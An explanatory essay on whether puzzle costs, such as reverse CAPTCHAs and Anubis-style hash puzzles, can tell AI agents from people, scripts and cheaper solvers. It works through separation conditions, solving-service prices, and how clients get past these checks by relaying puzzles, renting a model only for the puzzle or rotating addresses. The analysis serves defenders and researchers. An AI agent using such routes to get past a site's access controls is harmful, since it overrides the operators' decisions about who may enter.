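# Can the cost of solving a task tell AI agents from humans and from cheaper solvers?

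## What is a cost-asymmetry test, and whom is it meant to tell apart?

A cost-asymmetry test is a puzzle that a visitor must solve before an online service grants a request. Its designers choose a puzzle that costs some visitors much more to solve than others, or that costs much more to solve than to set. The cost may be money, computing time or a person's attention. Websites have used puzzles to keep out automated programs since the late 1990s. Their visitors now include AI agents, programs in which a language model reads information, decides what to do and acts, for example by browsing a site.

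*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reproduces one such exchange in full. A client, meaning whatever sends requests to a server, asks for access. The server replies with a 624-word laboratory report on six compounds, enzymes and receptors, and asks which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50 (the concentration of a substance that halves a biological activity). Both values appear in the fifth paragraph, among decoys such as storage temperatures and an early remark, later withdrawn, that the two receptors looked interchangeable. The client sends back a short structured reply naming CXCR4. The server checks this against its stored answer and lets the client in; it would refuse a wrong or malformed reply. The server doesn't need to understand the report, because it drew the values at random (8.35 micromolar for CXCR4 and 0.14 for GABA-A), put them into a prepared text and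 kept a copy.

### The clients and what they pay

A person could have sent that reply after reading the report in a browser. A script, which is a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model, could have searched the text for "IC50" and picked a nearby name. An AI agent could have passed the whole text to its model. Or a person could have given an agent a task on the site, and the agent came across the puzzle while doing it.

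The server sees only requests and replies, so it has to sort clients by what they do. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group at Nankai University, sorts them by three abilities under a time limit: acting (such as sending web requests), reasoning about unfamiliar text, and remembering earlier rounds of the exchange. An agent has all three and can use them in time. A script lacks at least one, and a person has all three but is too slow to use them within the limit. Under this scheme, a script that gains a language model and the means to act on its output becomes an agent.

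The scheme is a poor fit for a person who uses an agent. If the person reads the puzzle, the client runs out of time because humans read too slowly. If the agent handles everything, Xu and colleagues count the client as an agent. In both cases, the server cannot tell whom the client is acting for, which may be what a shop most needs to know.

What the agent pays, it pays by the token, the unit of text in which language models read and write. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three quarters of an English word. The charge has a physical basis. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers that training has fixed) from memory and do arithmetic with them. For the simplest case, a short text and a model that runs on one chip and uses all its parameters every time, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip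 time per token as

max( pN / bB , 2N / C ),

where N is the number of parameters, p the memory each one takes, B the speed at which the chip reads memory, C its arithmetic operations per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. Serving many requests at once spreads the memory reading among them. It does nothing for the arithmetic, about two operations per parameter for every token, or 140 billion operations per token for a model of 70 billion parameters. A larger model therefore costs more per token, and no amount of sharing brings the cost to zero.

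Sellers pass this on in their prices. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter of those prices for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed the same prices as Astra's. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills those tokens as output, so a one-word reply can cost far more than the price of one word.

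The receptor puzzle, with its question and instructions, is about 730 words, or roughly a thousand tokens. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and answer, then at the GPT-6.2 Astra price, reading costs about 0.8 cents and writing another 0.8 cents. The total of 1.6 cents is trivial for one visit but adds up to $16,000 over a million visits.

### What the tests are for

In November 1999 the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote a rival. MIT finished with 21,156 votes, Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, uses this story to explain the need for a test that admits only people. Free email services needed one too, because programs were signing up for thousands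 of accounts a minute. AI agents have made it harder to keep programs out, and some designers have turned to cost. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents interactive puzzles intended to make automated solving too slow and expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker.

A newer purpose of these tests is to admit only agents. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote, might want this, as might the many services that now offer agents their own interfaces. Xu and Li compare agents' tokens to human attention. A person spends time on each submission and an agent spends tokens, but a script uses almost no resources and can fill a queue with junk that agents then spend tokens reading. Xu and colleagues also worry about people who pose as agents to mislead real ones.

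Other operators don't mind who visits, as long as every visitor has to spend some resources. They can use proof of work, a puzzle that takes measurable computation to solve and almost none to check. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning gates, which make a language model spend tokens before it can reach a resource. The gates are meant to slow down mass scraping and attacks that overload a server without shutting agents out, since many agents work for real users.

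An operator who only wants to charge for access needs a puzzle that is expensive to solve, while one who admits only people or only agents needs a puzzle that reveals which kind of client has arrived. A puzzle's success at charging is little evidence that it can identify clients. At 1.6 cents a page, the receptor puzzle would cause heavy losses for someone scraping a million pages worth a tenth of a cent each, but it would not deter a reseller buying a $50 concert ticket, even if both used the same agent.

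A pass is also evidence only about the moment of solving. Xu and Li want to verify that a language model participates in an interaction, but they concede that a client can use a model for the puzzle and a script for everything after it. If one pass is good for a thousand requests, the 1.6 cents works out to 0.0016 cents per request.

### Three comparisons under one name

"Asymmetry" can refer to several different gaps, and an argument that establishes one of them often passes for an argument about another.

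Kumar and colleagues use the term "computational asymmetry" for the gap between the client's cost of solving a puzzle and the server's cost of making and checking it. The generation ratio is the client's cost divided by the server's. If a puzzle costs the server a tenth of a cent and the client a cent, the ratio is ten. If the ratio is below one, an attacker could exhaust the server just by requesting puzzles. But a high ratio doesn't identify the client, since solving the puzzle may cost a person, a script and an agent the same amount.

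The difference between the agent's cost and the person's is a solver gap, meaning a difference in cost, time or success rate between two kinds of client that face the same puzzle. This gap is awkward to measure because the agent spends money and the person spends time. At 238 words a minute, the silent reading speed that Xu and colleagues adopt, a person needs about three minutes just to read the receptor puzzle. At $15 an hour, that time costs about 77 cents, nearly fifty times the agent's bill. But if the person values the time at nothing, as a curious visitor with a free evening might, the person is cheaper than the agent. A time limit avoids having to price the person's time because it counts only minutes.

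The test is also meant to tell agents from cheaper solvers. A cheaper solver is anything that passes the test for less than the client its designers had in mind: a script, a small model, a specialised program or a hired person. An attacker can use any of these by relaying the puzzle, that is, passing it to someone or something else to solve, so the price that matters is the lowest one available. If GPT-6.2 Sol can answer the receptor question with the same number of tokens, passing costs 0.4 cents, even if the larger model would cost more. People can also be cheaper than machines. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), found services that sold human solutions to the distorted-word puzzles of the time for as little as $1 per thousand, or a tenth of a cent each. They argued for judging such puzzles by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the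 puzzle protects.

A test can do well on one of these gaps and fail on the others. A hash puzzle, the usual form of proof of work, may take the client thousands of times as much work as the server, but a plain script can solve it as easily as any agent. The receptor puzzle takes very little work for the server and a good deal for a person, but that doesn't show whether a clever script could answer it.

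### The 2003 idea and its reversal

CAPTCHA, the best-known test of this family, was not originally based on cost. According to course notes at Rutgers University, the search engine AltaVista made people retype distorted words in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. In 2000, von Ahn and three colleagues coined the name, which stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Their 2003 paper defines the idea precisely.

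In that paper, an AI problem is a set of questions, a rule for drawing questions at random, and the right answer to each. The problem is hard if no current program answers at least a share δ of the questions within a running time τ, and if researchers in the field agree that such a program would be difficult to find. A test is a CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if any program that passes it with probability above η could be used to solve the hard AI problem. On Yahoo's sign-up page, the hard problem was reading distorted text.

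The security of the test therefore depends on the assumption that nobody knows how to write a program that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a "hard" problem as one the community agrees is hard, and they note that many AI researchers expect every such problem to be solved eventually. They saw a consolation in that, because anyone who breaks the test has advanced AI. Their definition limits a program's running time but sets no other condition on the cost of solving. Once somebody writes a program that works, solving the test by machine can go from impossible at any price to almost free.

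They also insist that the test's code be public, with only its random choices secret. The receptor puzzle would not meet that condition, because Xu and Li have to hide their templates and questions. A script that knew them could answer by fixed rules. Xu and Li also advise changing the library from time to time.

Repeating a test can widen the gap between human and program pass rates. Suppose a person solves a puzzle with probability 0.9 and the best program with probability 0.1. If passing requires two correct answers on three fresh puzzles, and the attempts are independent, the person passes 97% of the time and the program about 3%. Using three puzzles also triples the work for everyone, and repetition can't separate the two if the program is as good as the person.

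A reverse CAPTCHA is an automated test that should be easy for AI agents and hard for people, scripts or both. It reverses the 2003 idea. Xu and colleagues describe the change as a move from problems that are easy for humans and hard for AI to problems that are hard for humans and easy for AI. A person with an hour to spare can answer the receptor question, so the test needs a time limit to keep people out. The original CAPTCHA could treat every machine alike, but a service for agents has to tell one machine from another. A task that people fail because it takes too much calculation, such as computing a hash in a second, is easy for a script. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of several existing reverse CAPTCHAs, which they think a ten-line script could pass.

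### Errors, and what would count as success

A cost-asymmetry test can fail by false acceptance, which lets in a client it should exclude, or by false rejection, which shuts out one it should admit. The terms come from identity checks. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the share of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the share of truthful claims that it denies. A puzzle instead tests what kind of client is visiting. Admitting an agent to a people-only site is a false acceptance, but admitting the same agent to Moltbook would be correct. A site whose puzzle depends on colour may falsely reject a colour-blind visitor.

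Making a test stricter usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A shorter time limit stops more people from posing as agents but also turns away honest agents that run on slow models. The results also depend on the mix of visitors. Suppose 900 scripts and 100 agents arrive at an agents-only service, and the test wrongly admits 5% of scripts and wrongly rejects 5% of agents. It admits 45 scripts and 95 agents, so nearly a third of those admitted are scripts. A service that only charges visitors can't make either error, but it can set the price too low to deter abuse or too high for ordinary visitors.

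A test is reliable if both error rates stay low for the visitors who actually come, including those who know how the test works, want to get past it and will use the cheapest solver they can find. Passing a trial against naive scripts is a much weaker result. A test is lasting if its operator can keep it reliable as models improve and tokens get cheaper by adjusting the difficulty, without inventing a new kind of puzzle. An operator may accept a test that isn't lasting. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time in which the client must answer, unlike a cipher that protects a secret for years, so a program that breaks it tomorrow doesn't affect who was admitted today.

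## What must hold for a cost difference to separate two kinds of client?

A client that meets a puzzle can solve it, pay somebody else to solve it, or leave. A client that cares only about gain stays when access is worth more than a pass costs. This depends on four quantities: c, the client's cost per attempt; p, its chance of passing on one attempt; n, the number of operations (posts, page loads, purchases) that one pass allows; and v, the value of each operation to the client.

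A client that passes with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, a pass costs c/p. For example, a client that pays 0.1 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in four spends 0.4 cents per pass. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *COGNITION* to price the solving of visual CAPTCHAs by language models that can read images. They also consider sites that allow only k attempts per session. The chance of passing within a session is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the client makes [1 − (1 − p)^k]/p attempts on average. Dividing the attempts by the chance of passing gives 1/p again. With p at 0.25 and three attempts allowed, the client makes 2.3 attempts per session, passes in 58% of sessions and still needs four attempts per pass. The limit makes a pass more expensive only if each new session adds a cost, such as the price of a new network address. Motoyama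 and colleagues reported in 2010 that many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures.

Since one pass covers n operations, each operation costs the client c/(p·n). Writing 1 for the kind of client the operator wants and 2 for the kind it doesn't, the test separates them only if

c₁/(p₁·n) < v₁ and c₂/(p₂·n) > v₂.

If the left-hand inequality fails, honest visitors leave, and if the right-hand one fails, unwanted visitors bear the cost and come in. The two inequalities imply that the ratio of c₂/p₂ to c₁/p₁ exceeds v₂/v₁, so the unwanted client's cost disadvantage must be larger than its advantage in value. If a spammer gains five times as much from a post as an ordinary user, a pass must cost the spammer more than five times as much. Judging whether a measured solver gap is large enough therefore requires comparing it with the gap in value.

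### Screening and signalling

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this condition with an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, but y units of it cost the low group y and the high group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everybody else, so qualifying raises a worker's wage by 1. Low-productivity workers won't qualify if y* is above 1, because the education would cost them more than they gain. High-productivity workers will qualify if y* is below 2, because it costs them only y*/2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

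A puzzle's difficulty corresponds to y*, and the value of a pass corresponds to the higher wage. Values of y* between 1 and 2 separate the two groups because education costs one group twice as much as the other. If the costs were equal, no value would separate them, and Spence concludes that a signal cannot distinguish applicants unless its cost falls as their productivity rises. He counts time and mental effort as costs along with money, so a person's minutes can be compared with an agent's tokens.

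He also shows that a cost difference isn't enough. If education came only in blocks of one unit and three units, no requirement would work, because one unit is too little to tell the groups apart and three are more than anyone would want. The operator of a puzzle likewise needs to be able to adjust its difficulty finely enough to land inside the window. Within the window, a stricter requirement uses more resources without sorting any better. That is a reason to set a puzzle near the easy end, with some margin if the operator is unsure what access is worth to abusers.

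Kurlat and Scheuer note that economists have traditionally chosen between the terms "signalling" and "screening" according to which party proposes the terms of the deal. A website announces its puzzle before the client does anything, so it is screening. It is also worse informed than Spence's employer, who learns each worker's productivity after hiring and corrects the wage offer. A website may never learn what kind of client it admitted, especially if the client behaves well, so it can hold a wrong belief about its test for a long time.

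### Charging without identifying

The separation condition does not include the server's cost. The generation ratio therefore shows whether handing out puzzles is practical for the operator, but not who solved them.

Even a very high ratio of client cost to server cost doesn't separate two kinds of client if both pay the same amount. Xu and Li report that their text puzzles take models 1,647 tokens on average, while the server spends a median of 327.6 microseconds making and checking each one. If tokens cost 50 cents per million and a processor core rents for five cents an hour, the client spends well over a hundred thousand times as much as the server. But any program that sends the text to the same model pays the same amount. Conversely, a puzzle that someone makes by hand for a dollar might separate people from programs very well and still be too expensive to hand out.

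Spence described a job market in which education costs both kinds of applicant the same. Suppose half the applicants have productivity 1 and half have productivity 2. An employer who believes that everyone without a certificate has productivity 1 pays them 1 and pays certificate holders the average, 1.5. Everyone then gets the certificate as long as it costs less than 0.5, so the employer learns nothing from it, and the requirement can persist indefinitely.

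Imposing a cost on every client can still be useful. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) proposes a scheme against people who run many fake accounts at once. Each account must produce a fresh response within every short time window, so the cost of keeping accounts active grows in proportion to their number. This limits how many accounts one budget can support. The proof holds whether the responses come from people (including hired workers), AI systems or a mixture, so the paper warns against reading the scheme as "an anti-AI mechanism".

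A uniform charge sorts clients by how much they value access, since those who value it at less than the price leave. If abusers gain less per operation than honest visitors, the charge can keep abusers out, and both inequalities then hold even if both kinds solve the task at the same cost. But the operator has learned how much visitors value access, and can infer their kind only to the extent that it correlates with that value.

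### The cheapest method a client can obtain

A client can relay a puzzle, so its c/p is that of the cheapest method it can obtain, including fees, and this limits any solver gap. If a hired worker will solve a puzzle for a program, the program pays the worker's price plus the cost of relaying the puzzle, however badly it would have done alone. According to the course notes from Rutgers University, relaying removes the intended asymmetry without breaking the CAPTCHA itself.

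Solving services limit what an attacker needs to pay, and their prices are low. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven services, each with 190,000 to 1.2 million monthly users, that charge $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions, or 0.01 to 0.5 cents each. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) gives $1 to $4 per thousand for services that use human workers. Wang and colleagues use an older, higher range of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost less than ten cents per success on the puzzle types it handled well and ten to a hundred times as much on the hardest ones. Even at two cents per human solution, an attacker has no reason to pay more for a model.

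A new kind of puzzle gives some protection until CAPTCHA-solving services can solve it. Microsoft deployed Asirra, a test in which visitors pick out pictures of cats, on one of its sites in December 2009. Motoyama and colleagues found that the service DeCaptcher was selling solutions to it five weeks later, at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Competition among workers pushed wages for solving CAPTCHAs down from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010.

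Writing special software was rarely cheaper than paying people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program that solved 30% of puzzles would need about 20 million successes to become cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per thousand, and sites usually changed their puzzles long before then. An operator who kept changing puzzles could therefore keep an attacker's lowest cost at the price of human labour. This calculation depends on the $10,000 development cost, but Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model needs no training for a particular puzzle type, so an attacker who rents one has little development cost to recover.

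A site meant only for agents often has to keep out scripts, and a script can rent a language model for the few seconds the puzzle takes. Xu and Li count such a script as meeting the requirement, because a model takes part. But if the operator wanted to know whether a model controls the client, letting the script through is a false acceptance. Passing may even cost less for the script than for a real agent. The agent will probably use the model it already runs on, while the script's owner can look for the cheapest one that gets the answer right.

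Researchers have measured a costly signal failing in this way in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. They scored how closely each application fitted the job advertisement and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models spread, a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value the score, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

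The platform introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored application fell sharply, and the score no longer predicted successful completion. Among applications written with the platform's tool, higher scores were associated with less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market with no written signal, and employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers fared worse because they had lost the cost advantage that made a good application informative.

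### One pass, many operations

In an illustrative case, a forum sets a puzzle that takes 2,000 tokens to read and answer. At $0.50 per million tokens, each attempt costs $0.001, and every attempt succeeds. One spammer sells counterfeit tickets and gains $0.01 per post. Another plants links to raise a site's search ranking and gains $0.0002 per post.

| Posts per pass | Cost per post | Ticket spammer's profit per post | Link spammer's profit per post |
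|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001 | $0.009 | −$0.0008 |
| 5 | $0.0002 | $0.0098 | 0 |
| 100 | $0.00001 | $0.00999 | $0.00019 |

If each pass allows one post, the ticket spammer pays and the link spammer gives up. Both use the same model at the same price, and the forum wants neither, so the puzzle deters the less profitable abuse without identifying anyone. If a pass covers 100 posts, the cost per post falls to $0.00001 and the link spammer returns. The link spammer breaks even at five posts per pass.

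Long passes also favour heavy users, so the wanted client can end up paying more per operation than the unwanted one. An honest agent that writes two posts and leaves pays $0.0005 for each, fifty times as much per post as a spammer who uses all 100. The condition should therefore count the operations a client actually carries out.

Motoyama and colleagues worked through a real case with the same price per puzzle, $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At an estimated revenue of about $0.00001 per spam email, a new webmail account paid for itself after about 100 messages. They warned against relying on the exact figures, since the revenue estimate came from a single study of a different kind of spam. They also pointed out that the email provider needn't catch every spammer, as long as it closes accounts before the hundredth message, which keeps n low enough that the puzzle costs more than the spam earns.

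An operator can lower n directly by setting a puzzle more often. Xu and Li recommend limits on how long a pass lasts and what it permits, but note that frequent puzzles burden ordinary agents. In the illustration, an agent that writes 1,000 useful posts would pay a dollar if it had to solve a puzzle before each one. Whether the agent stays depends on what those posts are worth, which the forum's operator doesn't know.

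### What the condition takes for granted

An operator who relies on a cost difference needs a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest method. If somebody finds a fixed rule that answers the puzzle, c₂ drops to almost nothing, and lengthening the text won't raise it again if the rule handles long texts as easily as short ones. Falling token prices reduce the lower bound more gradually.

The operator also has to assume that relaying is expensive or slow, but it is usually neither. In 2010, the median solution from a human service took 14 seconds. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* relies on short response windows, in which the network delay from relaying puts the attacker at a disadvantage. The author argues that a relayed response still has to be paid for even then, which is enough to charge clients but not to identify the solver.

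Binding a pass to one client deals with a narrower problem, the resale of finished passes. Paul and colleagues watched the traffic of solving services and found that workers obtained passes on their own machines and sent them to the attacker, who could use them anywhere because existing CAPTCHA passes weren't tied to the device or session that obtained them. Their remedy is an encrypted pass that contains a session identifier and a device fingerprint, so the server can reject it if it arrives from elsewhere. This stops the resale, but a client can still copy out a text puzzle, buy the answer and type it in from its own session. *ThermoCAPTCHA* addresses this by replacing the puzzle with a heat image of whoever is in front of the camera, which is harder to send by message than a one-word answer.

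Finally, the operator must know roughly what access is worth to each kind of client, and that value varies widely within a kind. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that five to ten of its thousands of customers generated 75% of its traffic. A price that discourages most abusers may therefore leave most of the abuse in place. An operator who sets the price too high may not find out, because the visitors who would have shown the mistake never arrive. Spence noticed the same problem in hiring, where employers never see evidence against their beliefs about a level of education that nobody chooses.

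### Whether probabilistic evidence is enough

A service may not need perfect separation. Spam filters work with probabilities, and a puzzle could be useful in the same way if passing it makes a client more likely to be an agent. In the earlier example, a test with 5% error rates admitted 95 of 100 agents and 45 of 900 scripts. Admitting everyone who passes is then worthwhile if the harm from admitting a script is less than about 2.1 times the benefit from admitting an agent. That may well be true for decisions such as who goes first in a queue.

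The reply is sound as long as scripts fail independently of one another and of how much their operators want access. Renting a model breaks that assumption. Suppose that a tenth of the scripts rent one and pass as often as agents do. The test now admits about 126 scripts along with the 95 agents, so agents are a minority. More rounds of puzzles would remove nearly all the scripts that follow fixed rules, but the 90 that rent a model would keep passing at the agents' rate, so agents could never make up more than about 53% of those admitted. In general, if a share r of unwanted clients can use the wanted clients' method, no number of rounds can multiply the odds in favour of a wanted client by more than 1/r.

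Renting is worthwhile only when n·v exceeds the price of a pass, so the scripts that rent are the ones with the most to gain. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a related problem, in which people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming the measure and less about what they would do unjudged. Applied to puzzles, the model implies that a pass would be weakest as evidence where access is most valuable.

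Gaming can also improve a measure, if the people who are good at it have the quality being measured. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either to assess their schools or to compete for places at top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when places were at stake, which fits the idea that wealthier students paid for preparation. The high-stakes scores predicted university results better than the low-stakes scores did. A student who prepares for an exam may learn something that helps at university. It's hard to see why an account with a solving service would make a visitor more likely to be an honest agent, though a site that only wanted customers with money to spend could reasonably count it in the visitor's favour.

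Xu and Li propose combining puzzles with other evidence in a score from 0 to 100 that expresses a service's confidence that a client is an agent. Observed behaviour adds the estimated probability that the client is an agent, times 100, while passing a puzzle adds the full 100. Xu and Li present the 100 as a decision to accept the evidence. It can't also be a probability, because in the example with 90 renting scripts, a client that passes one puzzle has a 43% chance of being an agent. To set a realistic figure, the service would need to estimate how many scripts rent models, which it could do only by watching what clients do after they get in.

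## Does a hash puzzle cost a crawler more than it costs a person?

Proof of work is the oldest kind of cost test, and its cost is the easiest to calculate because solving a puzzle takes a countable number of identical operations. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to compute a moderately slow function of each message before the email was accepted. The computing time would be barely noticeable for someone writing to a few friends but very large for a firm mailing a million strangers.

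Hashcash, an anti-spam scheme of the late 1990s, gave the puzzle its usual form. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. SHA-256, a common choice today, returns 64 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values. The server sends a random string, and the client adds a number to the end and hashes the result, trying different numbers until the first d digits of the hash are all zeros. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error. Each required zero makes success 16 times less likely, so the client needs 16^d attempts on average, or 65,536 for four zeros. By chance, about one client in twenty needs more than three times the average. The server checks the answer with one hash.

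In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton estimated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They first looked for the difficulty at which sending spam would stop being profitable, then for the difficulty that would limit its volume, assuming spammers solved the puzzles on hijacked home computers. The two estimates were similar. But data from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop many legitimate senders from sending as much mail as they did.

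In their calculation, everyone gets the same puzzle. Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that a mail system could set easy puzzles for senders with a good record and hard ones for everyone else. This makes the scheme work by having the reputation system tell senders apart. The puzzle only imposes the amount of work that the reputation system has set.

### What a pass costs a crawler

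The best-known hash puzzle on today's web belongs to Anubis, free software from 2025 that intercepts requests to a website. It is meant to deter crawlers, the programs that follow links and download pages in bulk, especially those that collect text for training language models. By default, a visitor must produce a hash with four leading zeros to get a pass that lasts seven days.

In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated what this would cost a crawler. The smallest free virtual machine on Google's cloud computed about two million SHA-256 hashes a second, so a pass took about 0.03 seconds. Ormandy used Anubis's 11,508 GitHub stars to estimate how many sites used it. Passes for all of them would take about six minutes of computing a week, which Ormandy priced at approximately $0.

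The calculation assumes that a crawler needs only one pass per site. On Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, a website operator writing as Symbiote reported serving over a million requests in a day to more than 500,000 addresses, all claiming to be the same version of the Safari browser. Another commenter, NobodyNada, pointed out that such a crawler would need 500,000 passes. At Ormandy's speed, those would take 4.3 hours of computing, which costs about 10 cents at cloud prices. Each pass then costs 0.00002 cents, a five-thousandth of what a human solver charged for a CAPTCHA in 2010. NobodyNada thought that even a small price might lead crawler operators to respect a site's limits on request rates, if that was cheaper than getting around them. But 10 cents may be too little to change an operator's behavior. And if the 500,000 addresses belong to hacked home computers, as Symbiote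 suspected, the crawler's operator isn't paying for the computing.

### What it costs a person

A person's browser usually solves the puzzle in JavaScript, which hashes more slowly than a program compiled for the machine. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria estimated in July 2026 that solving the puzzle takes 1.3 milliseconds in compiled code and 130 milliseconds in a browser, assuming speeds of 50 million and 0.5 million hashes a second.

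The gap looks smaller in measured figures. In *Anubis*, Tumbleson (2026) describes putting the software in front of a site with statistics for the video game *Halo Infinite*. The clients that solved the puzzle took 367 milliseconds on average, roughly twelve times the 31 or so that Ormandy's free machine takes. Some of those clients may have been crawlers, and a few slow phones could have raised the average.

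The person's time is also worth more than the crawler's computing time. At $15 an hour, waiting 367 milliseconds costs the person 0.15 cents, more than 7,000 times what the crawler pays for its pass. Nobody minds waiting a third of a second, but the operator can't raise the crawler's cost without lengthening the person's wait in the same proportion. The table uses Ormandy's speed for the crawler, the cloud price of 2.3 cents an hour that NobodyNada's calculation implies, and the average speed of Tumbleson's solvers for the person.

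| Leading zeros | Average hashes | Crawler's time | Crawler's cost | Person's wait | Value of the wait at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 s | 0.00002 cents | 0.37 s | 0.15 cents |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 s | 0.0003 cents | 5.9 s | 2.4 cents |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 s | 0.005 cents | 94 s | 39 cents |

The system administrator K. Ryabitsev-Prime encountered the cases in the bottom two rows on servers that host development of the Linux operating system. Bots had begun to solve the puzzle at difficulty 5, and at difficulty 6 the site was usable "only to extremely patient people". The administrators of the Haiku operating system's websites instead lowered the difficulty to 4 because people with weaker machines had complained about the wait, according to their forum thread *Fighting bad bots*.

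A puzzle would need about 330 million hashes to cost a crawler a tenth of a cent per pass, the old price of a human solution. The average client in Tumbleson's log would take half an hour to solve it. An operator who raises the difficulty to meet the separation condition drives people away before crawlers, unless those people value a page thousands of times more than the crawler does. Some do, if they urgently need one document and the crawler is fetching an old page for the tenth time, but an operator can't count on that.

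A seven-day pass favors the crawler even more, since a crawler that stays at one address can spread the 31 milliseconds it spends on the puzzle over thousands of pages. A crawler that changes address for almost every request loses this advantage, but it can afford to because each pass costs 0.00002 cents.

### What operators measured

Many operators saw their traffic fall sharply when they turned on Anubis, although the arithmetic suggests it should have almost no effect on a determined crawler.

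Tumbleson's site had about 2,000 players a day and was receiving over four million requests. In about its first six hours, Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges, and clients solved 1,479 of them, or 0.3%. The server's load fell from a level that had caused hours of downtime to almost nothing. Anubis also decided a good share of cases by name and address. It refused about 52,000 requests without a puzzle because they matched its lists of unwanted bots and networks, and it let in about 101,000, of which 60,000 came from Google's search crawler.

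Libraries and publishers had similar experiences. Duke University Libraries' book catalogue normally receives about one request a second from people. During the worst crawling it received more than 40 a second and stopped working. The libraries began to introduce Anubis in June 2025 and found that their sites responded much faster afterwards. In the forum thread *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of two Finnish publishing services, Journal.fi and Edition.fi, reported that traffic had fallen by 60–70% with no reports of blocked visitors. In *Snapshot of the load ap.space sees from AI crawlers*, julian reported a fall of about 92% on the discussion site activitypub.space. Terrat and Nason (2026) reported that the Canadian journal platform Érudit, which filters visits with Anubis, excluded more than half its traffic as bots in the summer of 2025.

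These are before-and-after comparisons by people dealing with a crisis, and none of them independently checked what kind of client sent the blocked requests. Some of the blocked visitors may have been people whose browsers failed the test. The lack of complaints at the Finnish services is encouraging, but people who are turned away from a site often leave without complaining. Still, a site with 2,000 players a day can't have lost hundreds of thousands of human visitors in six hours, so nearly all the traffic that disappeared there must have been automated.

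### Why it worked anyway

During a flood of requests one August day, git.friendi.ca, a site for developers of the social network software Friendica, issued at least 141,090 challenges to 136,393 addresses in about four hours, according to utzer (2026), who ran the site. Solving all of them would have taken about 70 minutes on Ormandy's free machine and cost less than three cents. In a short sample of the traffic, one group of clients that claimed to use a browser from an old Android phone solved none of its 11 challenges, and a second group failed all 12 of its own. The sample is tiny, and utzer couldn't tell whether the aim was to collect pages or to disrupt the site. But an operator who can send requests from 136,000 addresses can surely afford three cents, so the clients probably failed because their software couldn't solve the puzzle, not because solving it cost too much.

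Duke University Libraries give their readers the same explanation. Anubis gives the visitor's computer a short JavaScript program to run, and most bots can't run it. Anubis stops simple crawlers because they download a page's text without running its programs, so they can't take the test.

Xe Iaso, who created Anubis, defends it partly on the grounds that it forces crawlers to use headless browsers (full browsers that a program controls without a screen), even when the operator switches the hash puzzle off. Running a browser takes far more computing than downloading text, and Iaso hopes the extra expense will make abusive crawling unaffordable, as *My responses to The Register* explained in August 2025. A post on the blog of the storage company Tigris Data describes Anubis as a check that clients claiming to be browsers act like browsers. *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, a 2025 post on the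 project's own blog, conceded that adding proof of work "may have been a mistake".

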